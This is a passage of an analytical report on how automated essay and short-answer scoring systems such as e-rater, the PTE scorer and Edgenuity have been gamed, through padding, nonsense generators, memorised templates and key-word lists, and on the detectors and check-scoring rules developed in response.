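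FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* reports that a pupil in Virginia apparently found the same weakness in an ETS scoring program for schools. The pupil filled the first of eight paragraphs with repetitions of "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked" and got a 4, the highest mark. This is only one anecdote, from a group that campaigns against standardised testing, but it fits the experiment.

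Sixty-three essays are too few to show how often any one trick works, and 24 of them were written to get a low mark, which no real candidate would want. The participants could also ignore what a human reader would think of their essays. Many of them were experts, and defenders of automated scoring have argued that only good writers can fool the software. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might give inaccurate marks if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. ETS later added warnings for repetitive essays, and started using e-rater on the GRE in 2008.

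In the 2000 study, Powers and colleagues also tried a single general model for all prompts of the same type. They noted that this could make a test easier to coach for, but thought the benefit of rewarding the same features on every prompt might outweigh that risk. ETS later adopted this generic approach for the revised GRE, so a trick that works on one issue prompt should work on the others.

### Replacing one word in twenty

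Even a simple program can easily detect a copied paragraph. Bejar and colleagues tested a less obvious trick in a 2014 study, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). Software replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms, to imitate a candidate who memorises a list of substitutions and applies it during the test. Between 80% and 90% of the e-rater scores did not change.

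Almost any substitution would change an unrounded score, so these figures presumably refer to whole-number scores, where a small gain can be lost in rounding. The worked example of an e-rater-style score in the first section can be used to estimate the gain. If one word in twenty becomes three letters longer, the average word length rises by 0.15 letters, or half a standard deviation. Suppose the index of word rarity also rises by half a standard deviation. Each feature has a weight of .10, so the weighted sum grows by .10 and the mark by 0.15 of a point. This changes the rounded mark only if the essay was already within 0.15 of the next boundary, as about 15% of essays would be.

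The numbers in that example are invented, and its weights for these two features are about twice e-rater's average weights for GRE issue essays. Still, it shows that most scores can stay the same even if the program rewards every substitution.

Perelman objects that replacing 5% of the words is a very small change, only 10 words in a 200-word essay. By the same arithmetic, replacing 20% would add 0.6 of a point, provided the new words did not cause errors that the program detects. Random replacement may also understate what a candidate could gain, since some synonyms don't fit their sentences and a candidate could stick to words they know how to use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding a few rare words seldom helps, but it provides little evidence about heavier use.

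### The BABEL generator

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator. It turns one to three keywords into an essay of about 500 words. Cahill and colleagues trace its method to the Dada Engine, a program that generates random text from grammatical rules. The team chose which features to imitate largely from Attali and Burstein's published description of e-rater. They met once a week and finished in four weeks.

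BABEL essays have paragraphs, transitions and many long words, but no meaning. One that received a 6 from e-rater includes the sentence "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." All four scoring programs the team could access gave high marks to such essays. Pearson had refused in 2012 to let Perelman try its Intelligent Essay Assessor, saying he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

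To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use Score It Now, an ETS practice site for the GRE, and submitted 19 pairs of essays, each with one essay for each of the two GRE tasks. Perelman made some essays about twice BABEL's usual length by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random. All 38 essays got at least a 4, and 16 got a 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long.

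Perelman does not report how many essays of that length scored below a 6, so these figures don't show how much the extra length added. For contrast, Perelman notes that Mark Shermis, an advocate of automated scoring, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, which gave it only 2s and 3s. But Lincoln was not answering a test question, so a human reader who followed the marking guide might not have scored the speech much higher.

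The experiment shows that an essay can get e-rater's top mark without meaning anything, but not that a candidate could get a high GRE score this way. No one can run BABEL in a test centre, and a human reader would immediately recognise the result as nonsense. Under the GRE check scoring that Wendler and Bridgeman describe, with its half-point limit on the gap between human and machine marks, e-rater's high mark would only bring in a second human reader. A BABEL essay would do well only on a test scored entirely by machine.

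### Why a weighted sum overrates nonsense

Cahill and colleagues at ETS repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They selected 100 prompts, 20 from each of five writing tasks. Two of the tasks came from a graduate admissions test, one from a test for future teachers and two from a test of English proficiency. The researchers chose keywords for each prompt and had BABEL generate at least 1,000 essays on it. They report a total of 106,239 essays, although the numbers for the five tasks add up to 109,211. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or 5.

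A 2016 version of the scorer added measures of grammaticality, coherence and the use of source material. It gave many more 3s on three of the tasks, but the marks barely changed on the teachers' test. They did not change at all on the English task that asks candidates to summarise and compare two sources. Nearly every BABEL essay on that task still got a 5, by Perelman's reading of the charts. This is worrying because a summary depends more on content than a general opinion essay does.

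According to Cahill and colleagues, e-rater uses the value of each feature but doesn't check whether real essays ever have such values. BABEL essays get a high weighted sum because they score well on enough of the features that usually accompany good writing.

In the worked example from the first section, an average essay gets 3.6, and each standard deviation above average on word length or word rarity adds 0.15. A nonsense essay with 6.1 letters per word and a rarity index of 100 is five standard deviations above average on both. If it is average on everything else, it gains 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 points, for a mark of 5.1, which rounds to 5.

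The slope of 0.15 may be accurate for honest essays, nearly all of which lie within two or three standard deviations of the average. Beyond that range, the program has no human marks to learn from, so it extends the straight line. A human reader's marks would rise as the vocabulary became richer, then fall once it made the essay incomprehensible. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal failure.

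Adding BABEL essays to the training set would not fix a linear model, because such a model cannot reward a feature up to a point and then penalise more of it. The regression would have to reduce the feature's weight for every essay, which would make the marks of ordinary essays less accurate. A separate program that detects strange essays before they are scored avoids this problem.

### ETS's detector

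E-rater already had advisory flags, automatic warnings that a response is unusual and its machine score should not be trusted. In high-stakes tests, a flagged essay usually goes to a human reader. None of the BABEL essays triggered an existing flag, so Cahill and colleagues developed a new one.

The researchers first collected real essays on the same prompts, with a distribution of e-rater scores similar to that of the BABEL essays. The program therefore had to distinguish BABEL essays from real ones that e-rater had scored equally highly, which is harder than separating nonsense from average work. They then compared each feature in the two groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the shares of each group that fall below the same value. The statistic is 1 if every real essay is below some level of word rarity and every BABEL essay is above it,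 and 0 if the two distributions are identical.

| Feature | Difference between BABEL and real essays, range over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary sophistication | 1.00 |
| Grammaticality | .97–1.00 |
| Word length | .97–.99 |
| Collocations and prepositions | .93–.99 |
| Organisation | .39–.77 |
| Development | .26–.77 |
| Mechanics | .21–.37 |

Cahill and colleagues trained a random forest to detect BABEL essays, using e-rater's feature values for about 165,000 essays. A random forest builds many decision trees and takes their most common classification. Each tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the average word length exceeds a certain value. Unlike a weighted sum, a tree can therefore count a very high value against an essay. The detector made no errors on the remaining 41,260 essays, including 21,851 from BABEL.

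The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because the BABEL essays' vocabulary was so extreme that they were easy to find. With a difference of 1.00 on vocabulary, a single cut-off on that feature would separate the two groups almost perfectly within each task.

A detector must also avoid flagging honest candidates' essays. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from real tests, and it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (The abstract's figure of 76 covers only the summary task.) Human readers had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, and had given 31 a mark of 1 and one a mark of 2. None of the flagged essays was good, and in a high-stakes test a false alarm would only lead to another human reading.

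One of the flagged essays, about an invasive flatworm, calls the reading passage the "perusing section" and says "characteristic predators" instead of the usual *natural predators*. Cahill and colleagues don't say how the candidate produced this wording. It looks as though someone replaced ordinary words with synonyms from a thesaurus, much as in the 2014 experiment, but less skilfully.

The researchers also tried a more general approach, measuring how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. They represented each word as a list of 300 numbers derived from its contexts in a huge collection of news articles, so words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. They then averaged the similarity of all pairs of words in each essay, leaving out very common words such as *the*. The mean score on each of the five tasks was between .092 and .096 for BABEL essays and between .103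 and .135 for real ones. On four of the tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only reached the level of the least cohesive real ones, but on the summary task the two groups overlapped considerably.

This measure comes closer to what is wrong with a BABEL essay than word length does. Cahill and colleagues point out that the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" still makes no sense when *rowdy* and *greed* replace *boisterous* and *gluttony*. But shuffling an essay's sentences would leave this measure unchanged, just as it leaves length and vocabulary unchanged, and a rambling essay that kept repeating words about the topic could score well on it.

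### Catching the tool or the strategy

Perelman replied in 2020 that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", since nobody could use BABEL during a test. BABEL was meant to show what e-rater rewards. Perelman argued that the detector does not fix that weakness and will almost certainly miss students who use the same strategies by hand, padding their essays and memorising long, rare words.

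The ETS results partly support this. The detector works because BABEL essays have values that real essays never have. A student who puts 40 memorised words into an otherwise normal essay would probably stay within the normal range and go undetected. Cahill and colleagues say that BABEL essays may be easier to identify than reasonable text with some nonsense mixed in. They describe a common pattern in which someone finds a way to game a scorer and the developers then block it, but they consider it more important to develop features that measure the parts of writing skill the current ones miss.

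Perelman did not test, however, whether students can gain much by using the strategy in moderation. Cahill and colleagues doubt that an essay with only a fraction of BABEL's nonsense would fool e-rater as successfully, citing the experiment in which most scores stayed the same. A useful test would replace more than 5% of the words without generating the whole essay. Researchers could ask students to take at least a fifth of their words from a memorised list, then check how much e-rater's marks rise and how many essays the detector flags.

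Human readers have long noticed this kind of coaching. Perelman quotes a 1983 report from Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of placement essays that used *however*, *accordingly* and *therefore* in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. A program that marks one essay at a time and counts connecting words as a sign of organisation would raise each student's score for using them.

### How well the other flags work

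According to Perelman, e-rater also flags essays that repeat themselves excessively, are off-topic, restate the prompt, are too short or too long, or have a structure the program cannot analyse. ETS researchers tested a combination of flags on GRE essays from 2006 and 2007. Wendler and Bridgeman report that the flags caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human readers had scored 0. The flags sent only about 1% of issue essays and 3% of argument essays to a second reader.

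These results are good, but they concern responses that a human reader would reject outright, such as off-topic ones. Most of the overrated essays in the 2001 experiment gained less than two points. A high detection rate for essays marked 0 does not show that the flags would catch these smaller gains, such as when a writer turns a 3 into a 4 by padding.

Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, examined whether advisory flags identify responses that the machine is likely to score differently from human readers. Some flags did this more consistently than others across tasks and measures. Human and machine scores agreed reasonably well on three of the study's four tasks, so those tasks had fewer large discrepancies to detect.

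The flag for long essays shows why such warnings are hard to set. ETS originally applied it to essays of more than 800 words, but this flagged a substantial number of GRE essays, most of them between 800 and 1,000 words. In that range, 35% of the issue essays and 74% of the argument essays had received a score of 6 from human readers. ETS therefore raised the limit to 1,000 words. The change was sensible for honest candidates, but it also let Perelman's essays of 950 to 999 words avoid the flag.

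Flags are most useful for catching tricks that leave traces honest writing doesn't, such as copied paragraphs or BABEL's vocabulary. Padding and well-chosen rare words are harder to flag because they also occur in good essays. Lowering the flagging thresholds to catch more gaming would send more honest essays to human readers, reducing the savings that automated scoring is meant to provide.

Large language models can now produce essays that have the right features and also make sense. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) compares human and e-rater marks for GRE essays from several models. E-rater tended to give higher marks. For one model, human readers gave 32% of the essays a 1, while e-rater gave 44% of them a 4. The essays had almost flawless language but little depth, and e-rater's features mainly measure language.

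Hao (2026), a research director at ETS, argues in *AI-assisted Writing* that this does not make e-rater flawed. Hao says AI has changed the assumptions behind such scorers, because correct and well-organised prose used to be a sign that the writer could also reason. The problem mainly affects unsupervised writing, since a test centre can keep AI tools out. A cohesion measure like the one for BABEL would probably help little, because AI-generated essays stay on topic. Hao reports that other methods can detect these essays with high accuracy, and recommends adding such checks before scoring wherever the rules forbid AI. Hao expects the detectors to need continual updates as new models appear.

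## Memorised text in operational tests

Candidates can memorise text beforehand and type it in at the test centre, where they can't use BABEL or a chatbot. Researchers have found signs of this on two large tests, the GRE and the Pearson Test of English. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that run the tests.

### A half-point gap on the GRE

Ramineni, Williamson and Weng compared e-rater's marks with human marks on GRE essays from July 2009 to February 2010. Wendler and Bridgeman summarise the study, and these are some of its results for the issue task.

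| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

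E-rater gave essays from mainland China an average of 0.45 of a point more than human readers did. For every other group in the comparison, the standardised difference was less than 0.10, which ETS considers acceptable. Mainland China ranked third of five Asian test locations on human scores but first on e-rater scores. Only about 4% of the essays came from mainland China, so the gap raised the overall average by only about 0.02 of a point.

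Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali had reported a gap of the same size in 2012, with averages of 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human readers. They found only a small difference for Taiwan, which shares a language with mainland China, so they looked for a cultural cause instead of a linguistic one. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China teach students to memorise large passages of generic, grammatical text. In a passage Perelman quotes, they say human readers may give such text a fairly low mark for being somewhat off topic, while e-rater gives it a high one. They took the smaller gap on the argument task as support for this explanation, because generic text is harder to fit into a critique of one particular argument.

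Ramineni, Williamson and Weng found other possible causes. Issue essays from mainland China were longer than average and scored higher for organisation and vocabulary, but they also contained more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. Five expert readers then re-marked the essays with the largest gaps between human and machine marks, including 90 issue essays from China. The researchers concluded that e-rater gives too much credit for length, is too lenient on language errors and occasionally gives too little credit for content.

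Part of the problem is how e-rater combines its features. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) report in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* that human readers seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A reader might decide that an essay with many serious errors can't get more than a 3, however long it is, but in a weighted sum, length can make up for the errors. With the invented weights from the first section, an essay whose error rate is one standard deviation worse than average loses 0.30 of a point. If its discourse elements are one standard deviation longer than average, it gains 0.45, for a net gain of 0.15.

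### How far the data separate the explanations

Memorisation and excess credit for length are hard to separate, because memorised passages make an essay longer. They can also improve its organisation and vocabulary, while the errors come from the candidate's own sentences. If a candidate makes 20 errors in 200 words and then adds 150 correct words from memory, the error rate drops from 10 per 100 words to 5.7, although the candidate's own English is no better. But a candidate who memorised nothing could also write a long essay with many errors.

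Perelman suggests another cause, which is that e-rater's classroom version detects only about 40% of errors with articles such as *a* and *the*, and this may favour Mandarin speakers. But it should also raise the marks of candidates from Taiwan, and probably those from Japan and Korea, whose main languages have no articles either, and the GRE data show no such effect. The contrast between China and Taiwan is less clear on the TOEFL. According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that e-rater inflated TOEFL marks for students from Taiwan, Korea and Hong Kong as well as China.

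The 2018 report by Ramineni and Williamson contains more direct evidence of memorisation. *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a TOEFL teacher's blog post on TOEFL Resources, quotes the report's findings on "shell text", or stock wording. Expert readers found shell text in many essays from China, often alongside wording copied from the question. They recognised it by generic statements, paragraphs that began with the same sentence structure, and a loss of cohesion after the first few memorised sentences.

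However, the readers found shell text especially common in argument essays, where the score gap was smaller. This weakens the 2012 reasoning that the argument task leaves less room for memorised text. Both findings could be right if shell text adds less to the e-rater score on that task. The readers described argument essays padded with shell text as only three paragraphs long, with few ideas and poor language.

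The readers also said that they are trained to treat shell text neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. A gap between human and e-rater scores can therefore appear even if readers don't penalise memorised text, because they ignore it while e-rater counts its words. The readers' neutrality may also explain why Bejar and colleagues found no effect of shell language on GRE scores. They examined scores from human readers, so their result doesn't show whether shell language raises e-rater's scores.

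Memorised text probably accounts for some of the gap, but these studies can't show how much. Researchers could find out by comparing essays of similar length and accuracy that contain different amounts of memorised text.

### ETS's check score

Because of this gap, ETS decided not to average e-rater's marks with human ones on the GRE. Wendler and Bridgeman explain that averaging could have introduced serious bias, so ETS used e-rater's mark only as a check score, which could differ from the human mark by at most half a point. In some chapters of their book, the rule is instead that e-rater's rounded mark had to equal the human mark. The two rules are almost identical because readers give whole numbers. If a reader gives a 3, any e-rater mark between 2.5 and 3.5 confirms it.

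ETS expected about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second human reading. It chose the half-point limit because no group's reported scores differed enough under that limit to cause concern.

Check scoring greatly reduces the benefit of an inflated machine mark but doesn't quite remove it. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, and any human reader has a 50% chance of giving it a 3, a 25% chance of giving it a 2 and a 25% chance of giving it a 4. Memorised text raises e-rater's mark from 3.0 to 3.9. The table shows the expected score under check scoring, and under a rule that averages the human and machine marks if they are within one point of each other.

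| First reader's mark | Chance | Check scoring | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 50% | 3.00 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 25% | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| Expected score | | 3.13 | 3.34 |

Without the memorised text, the expected score would be 3.00 under both rules. The memorised text raises it by 0.34 of a point under averaging and by 0.13 under check scoring. The candidate still gains under check scoring because the inflated mark confirms a generous reader's 4, while a harsh reader's 2 goes to a second reader.

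ETS also looks for memorised text directly. By 2009 it had software that finds passages very similar to those in other candidates' essays, and it still uses such software on all GRE essays. Hao wrote in June 2026 that automated scoring systems typically screen for memorised responses before assigning a score.

Candidates can avoid a similarity check if nobody else uses their text. The blog TOEFL Resources says that wealthy students hire teachers to write text just for them. In its account, a student learns five or six opening sentences, such as one claiming that the topic "can improve our overall physical condition", and chooses whichever suits the question. The student then adds a memorised sentence about the importance of health. If the student does this in both body paragraphs, 15% to 20% of the essay is in perfect English, which is too little to get the essay flagged as off topic.

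A third defence was to change the questions. ETS wrote variants of its GRE prompts with more specific instructions, such as to examine an argument's unstated assumptions and explain what follows if they are wrong, which a general memorised essay doesn't do. In a trial with 17,356 usable essays, e-rater's marks correlated with human marks at .82 on the issue variants and .74 on the argument variants. But the writers were volunteers with little reason to game the test, so the trial doesn't show that the variants discourage memorisation. The trial also used generic e-rater models, which don't check whether an essay follows the prompt's specific instructions, so human readers have to enforce them.

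### Whether e-rater now counts towards the GRE score

Accounts of the GRE's scoring rule conflict, partly because the rule seems to have changed. ETS introduced e-rater on the GRE in 2008, although one chapter in Wendler and Bridgeman's book gives the year as 2007. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, wrote that as of 2015 e-rater provided only a check score. In their ETS report *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) still describe check scoring as the current method and argue for replacing it with one that combines human and machine marks.

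Most later accounts say that ETS made this change. Perelman wrote in 2020 that e-rater provides half of the final score. Magoosh's *Who grades the GRE essays?* and PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, both from test-preparation companies, say that ETS averages the human and e-rater marks if they agree closely. Open Exam Prep's *GRE Analytical Writing* says instead that the human mark stands if the two are within one point. ETS's own page doesn't settle the question. Most likely, ETS used check scoring until at least 2017, switched to averaging by 2020 and still uses it.

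ETS had a statistical reason to prefer averaging. In a study of 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice, Bridgeman used different scoring methods on one attempt to predict the human-marked score on the other. Averaging one human mark with e-rater's predicted that score to within half a point for 77.7% of people, compared with 76.6% for two human marks and 75.5% for check scoring. Averaging was slightly more accurate across all candidates, but an overall figure can hide a large error for a small group.

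If ETS averages the marks, a gap of 0.45 would raise the average score of candidates from mainland China by up to about 0.2 of a point. A smaller gap on the argument essay no longer offsets part of this, because the issue essay has been the only writing task since the GRE was shortened, a change that ETS's *Using Scores* dates to 22 September 2023. However, the 0.45 comes from essays written in 2009 and 2010, and ETS has changed e-rater since then, so the current gap could be quite different.

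The TOEFL has averaged human and e-rater marks with a much looser limit on how far they can differ. According to a passage from the 2012 study quoted by the TOEFL Resources blog, a second person read an essay only if the two marks differed by at least 1.5 points on a five-point scale. An e-rater mark just under 1.5 points too high would raise the essay's mark by almost 0.75. By the blog's calculation, this could add up to 2.25 points to the 30-point writing score without a second human reading.

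### How a Pearson template works

The Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE) is a computer-marked test that people take to qualify for university places, jobs and visas. For its essay task, candidates write an argument of 200 to 300 words. The test draws on a large pool of questions, so memorising a finished essay for each one is impractical. Many candidates instead memorise a template, a text with gaps that they fill in from the question.

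Hughes and Clesham say memorised responses are by far the most common way candidates game the PTE. They found the same templates in answers to many different questions, which suggests that candidates had not obtained the questions in advance. They also quote research linking intense test preparation to Australia's strict language requirements for permanent residency.

*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a template found online. It begins "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge" and has about 225 words and four gaps. A candidate who fills the gaps with *remote working* or *electric cars* has an essay of the required length. The template has features that scoring programs reward, such as unusual words (*preponderant*), linking phrases (*needless to say*) and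 varied sentences. It also contains at least two grammatical mistakes, which anyone who memorises it will repeat.

Since the PTE began in 2009, its scoring program has given zero to responses it recognises as completely off topic. This stopped simple templates, but Hughes and Clesham say newer ones can seem relevant even to expert readers. In 2022 Pearson added a detector that gives each essay a gaming score from 0 to 1. An essay with a gaming score above a set threshold automatically gets a mark of zero.

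### Matching an essay against known templates

Samant and colleagues, who worked on the detector at Pearson, say it has a list of known templates, divided into shorter pieces because candidates sometimes combine parts of several templates. The program moves a window of a few words along the essay and compares the text in the window with the template pieces and the question.

The program can detect inexact matches because it uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. For example, changing *upsurge* to *surge* takes two deletions, so such a small edit won't necessarily hide a copied passage.

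The program then counts the words that match no template, those that match no part of the question and those that match neither. It records each count as a number and as a percentage of the essay, which gives six features. If 180 words of a 250-word essay match templates and another 20 match the question, 50 words, or 20%, count as the candidate's own. A random forest, the same type of classifier as ETS's BABEL detector, combines the six features into the gaming score.

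A more conventional classifier would learn directly from the wording of the labelled essays. Samant and colleagues avoided this approach because such a classifier tends to learn the particular templates in the training set and miss new ones. With their method, Pearson can add a template to the list without retraining the classifier.

They used 319 essays that experts had labelled as having little or no templated text, some, or a significant amount. They trained the detector on 213 of these essays to identify those with a significant amount, and tested it on the other 106, with the following results.

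| Expert label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Significant templated text | 32 | 23 |
| Some, little or none | 0 | 51 |

The detector's precision, the share of flagged essays that were heavily templated, was 100% (32 out of 32). Its recall, the share of heavily templated essays that it flagged, was 58% (32 out of 55). Some of the 23 it missed contained less templated text than the ones it caught, and others used templates that weren't on the list. Pearson set a high threshold because a false alarm could give an honest candidate a zero.

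All 32 flagged essays were flagged correctly, but with so few, the true share of wrong flags could be as high as about 9%. More than half of the labelled essays were also heavily templated, and precision falls when templates are rarer. If 5% of candidates relied heavily on templates and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would correctly flag about 290 of every 10,000 essays and wrongly flag 95. About a quarter of the flags would then be mistakes. To guard against this, Pearson adjusts the threshold using recent test essays and has people check a sample of the flagged essays.

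In Hughes and Clesham's larger sample of 2,000 essays, the detector flagged only 16 that both human raters had cleared. Pearson reviewed these 16 and decided the detector was right every time, because they all contained a lot of text from known templates. Raters do often miss templates they haven't seen before, but Pearson did the review itself and looked only at cases where it could overrule the raters.

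### Detection rates rise and fall

After Pearson released its first detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues suspected that candidates were still using templates, but new ones. Recent essays and social media confirmed this. Online coaches were saying that the "algorithm had changed" and that Pearson had banned templates.

Pearson added templates from the internet to its list and developed ways to find others itself. Hughes and Clesham describe one method, which compares many candidates' responses and extracts long passages that they share. Researchers then remove ordinary linking phrases, such as *in conclusion*, so that the detector doesn't penalise candidates for using them.

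Samant and colleagues plotted the detection rate over several months. It jumped with each release of a new model, then declined as coaches recommended different templates. They call this adaptive adversarial drift and compare it to spam and fraud detection. The jumps are good evidence that many candidates had switched templates, because an updated list would have found little if they had stopped using templates.

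Pearson removed the dates and percentages from the published chart, so readers can't tell how quickly candidates adapt or what share of them the detector catches. A falling rate could mean either that fewer people use templates or that more people use ones the detector misses. Pearson could distinguish the two by running its newest detector on a random sample of essays from each earlier month.

Measured recall also goes out of date. The 58% figure applies to the essays and template list in the 2025 study. If candidates adopt templates that are not on the list, recall falls even though the program and its threshold stay the same.

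### Human raters and new coaching advice

In 2024 Pearson added human raters for two PTE speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. Candidates had memorised templates for these tasks as well. In one template for the image task, the speaker lists colours and numbers, which some candidates choose before seeing the picture. Raters see whether the detector has found significant evidence of gaming, some, or little to none. If the rater's content score differs from the program's, a senior rater decides.

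This arrangement can handle borderline cases in which an automatic zero would be too risky. In a field test with 998 people, speaking scores with and without the human raters correlated at .95. But those raters didn't see the detector's evidence, so the result doesn't show how well raters use it. The correlation is also weak evidence about the minority of test-takers who use templates.

Coaching advice has changed along with the detectors. According to Samant and colleagues, online videos increasingly warn that a template alone won't earn a high score. The videos tell candidates to write about the topic, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid errors in the text they add. Samant and colleagues find this encouraging, because the advice amounts to answering the question in correct English.

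They don't report how many videos they examined or whether candidates follow the advice, and the videos still recommend templates. But a candidate who has to write half an essay needs to know more English than one who fills four gaps with a single phrase. If detectors keep raising the amount of original writing that a good score requires, templates will save less work, and practising English will become a better use of the candidate's time.

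## Short answers: key words without understanding

A memorised template helps little when a question asks why Constantinople grew rich or which disease a patient has. Such questions test knowledge of the content, and answers range from one word to a few sentences. Markers normally ignore spelling and grammar as long as they can tell what the student means. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, use the example of a question about pandas' favourite food. The expected answer is "Pandas eat bamboo", but "bamboo" and "Pendas are eating bambboo" are just as good.

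Essay features such as length and rare words are poor measures of what a student knows in a short-answer test, since a one-word answer can deserve full marks. Short-answer scorers instead look for the words that a student who knows the answer would probably use. The simplest programs search for key words from a list. Others measure how much an answer overlaps with a model answer, or with answers that people have already marked. Many learn from a large set of marked answers which words and sequences of words tend to appear in answers with high marks.

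All these methods work because students who understand a subject tend to use its terms. But a student can list the terms without knowing how they relate, or explain the idea correctly without using them.

### A list that outscores a correct answer

One question that Ding and colleagues used asks students to explain how pandas in China are similar to koalas in Australia and how both differ from pythons. Suppose the model answer is "Pandas eat only bamboo and koalas eat only eucalyptus, so both are specialists, but pythons are generalists."

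A simple scorer might give a quarter of the marks for each of the key words *bamboo*, *eucalyptus*, *specialist* and *generalist*. Another might count how many of the model answer's eight main words appear in the student's answer. Those eight words are the four above plus *panda*, *koala*, *python* and *eat*. Both would ignore plural endings.

| Answer | Key words | Overlap with model answer | Correct? |
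|---|---|---|---|
| The panda and the koala each live on one kind of plant and would starve without it, while the python will swallow almost any animal. | 0 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Yes |
| Panda koala bamboo eucalyptus specialist python generalist | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 | Makes no claim |
| Pandas and koalas are generalists, but pythons are specialists that eat only bamboo and eucalyptus. | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | No |

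Neither scorer measures how the words fit together, so both give full marks to the answer that gets everything backwards. The correct answer in plain words scores lowest. A program trained on marked answers might do better, but only if enough of those answers had earned marks for phrases like "one kind of plant" or lost them for "koalas are generalists".

### Key words on Edgenuity

Edgenuity, an American online teaching platform, used a rule that was even easier to satisfy. For some questions, an answer got 100% if it contained at least one key word and 0% if it contained none, according to the company's website, as quoted in The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*. Under this rule, a student who doesn't know the answer does best by listing as many guesses as possible. If each guess has an independent 20% chance of being a key word, ten guesses have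 a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of including at least one.

*Covid-Strapped Schools Are Using AI To Grade* (Low, 2020) reprints a report from The Verge on how pupils exploited such rules during the pandemic, when more than 20,000 schools used the platform. A 12-year-old in Los Angeles got 50 out of 100 on his first history assignment, less than a second after submitting it. His mother, the history professor Dana Simmons, studied the correct answers the platform showed afterwards and guessed that it was searching for key words. From then on her son wrote two sentences for each short answer, followed by a list of possibly relevant words, and got full marks.

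Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020), a post on an education blog, quotes one of his answers, about Constantinople's wealth, which ends "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa". But the two sentences before this list explain that the city lay between two seas and between Europe and Asia Minor, which made it a hub for trade. Many teachers would have given a good mark for those two sentences alone. The example shows that the program did not penalise nonsense, but it does not show that a pupil who knew nothing could do well.

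Other pupils' accounts are better evidence of that. Two pupils at other schools often pasted the question into the answer box, and one of them received full credit "pretty much every time". A third submitted batches of related words only when "completely clueless", and said this usually worked. A fourth found lists of the exact key words online and said he would not have passed an algebra course without them.

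The Verge spoke to only eight students, and a developer familiar with the platform estimated that short answers made up less than 5% of its content. The reports therefore don't show how much the trick distorted grades overall. Key-word scoring may also have hurt honest students. The Clarke County Tribune quotes a high school student in Nevada who received an estimated 30 to 40 automatic zeros and said the system graded on key words.

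Edgenuity did not reply to The Verge. In a statement to the public radio programme Here & Now, quoted by Curmudgucation, the company said that its algorithms should not "supplant" teachers' grading but were "only to provide scoring guidance to teachers". Teachers could change the marks, but Simmons and most of the students interviewed had never seen one do so, and a suggested mark that nobody checks is in effect the final mark. Imagine Learning (2024), the company that now offers Edgenuity, has since added an AI tool to the platform's successor. The tool suggests comments on short pieces of writing, and teachers can edit or ignore them.

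Simmons also noted that her son had parents with graduate degrees and an interest in technology, and she worried that such tricks would widen inequalities between students.

### Measuring the gain before a scorer goes into use

Pupils using Edgenuity found the weakness after schools had adopted the platform. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) argued that developers should assess the risk before launch. They proposed a general method for doing so and demonstrated it on open-source short-answer scorers from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a public contest.

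The method is to take real answers, alter them all in a fixed way that adds nothing of value, and score both versions. The average gain is

Γ = (1/*N*) × Σ [score of altered answer *i* − score of original answer *i*],

where *N* is the number of answers and Σ means adding up the differences. If three answers go from 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 2 and 2, for example, the gain is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 of a point. Because each answer serves as its own comparison, differences in students' knowledge cannot explain the gain.

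Higgins and Heilman patented the method with three ETS colleagues. The patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, describes a trial with three scorers, which it calls JZ, LT and XC, on ten questions. The researchers used three kinds of alteration:

- repeating the whole answer once or twice;
- adding 15 or 30 words from the question;
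- adding between 5 and 30 general academic words.

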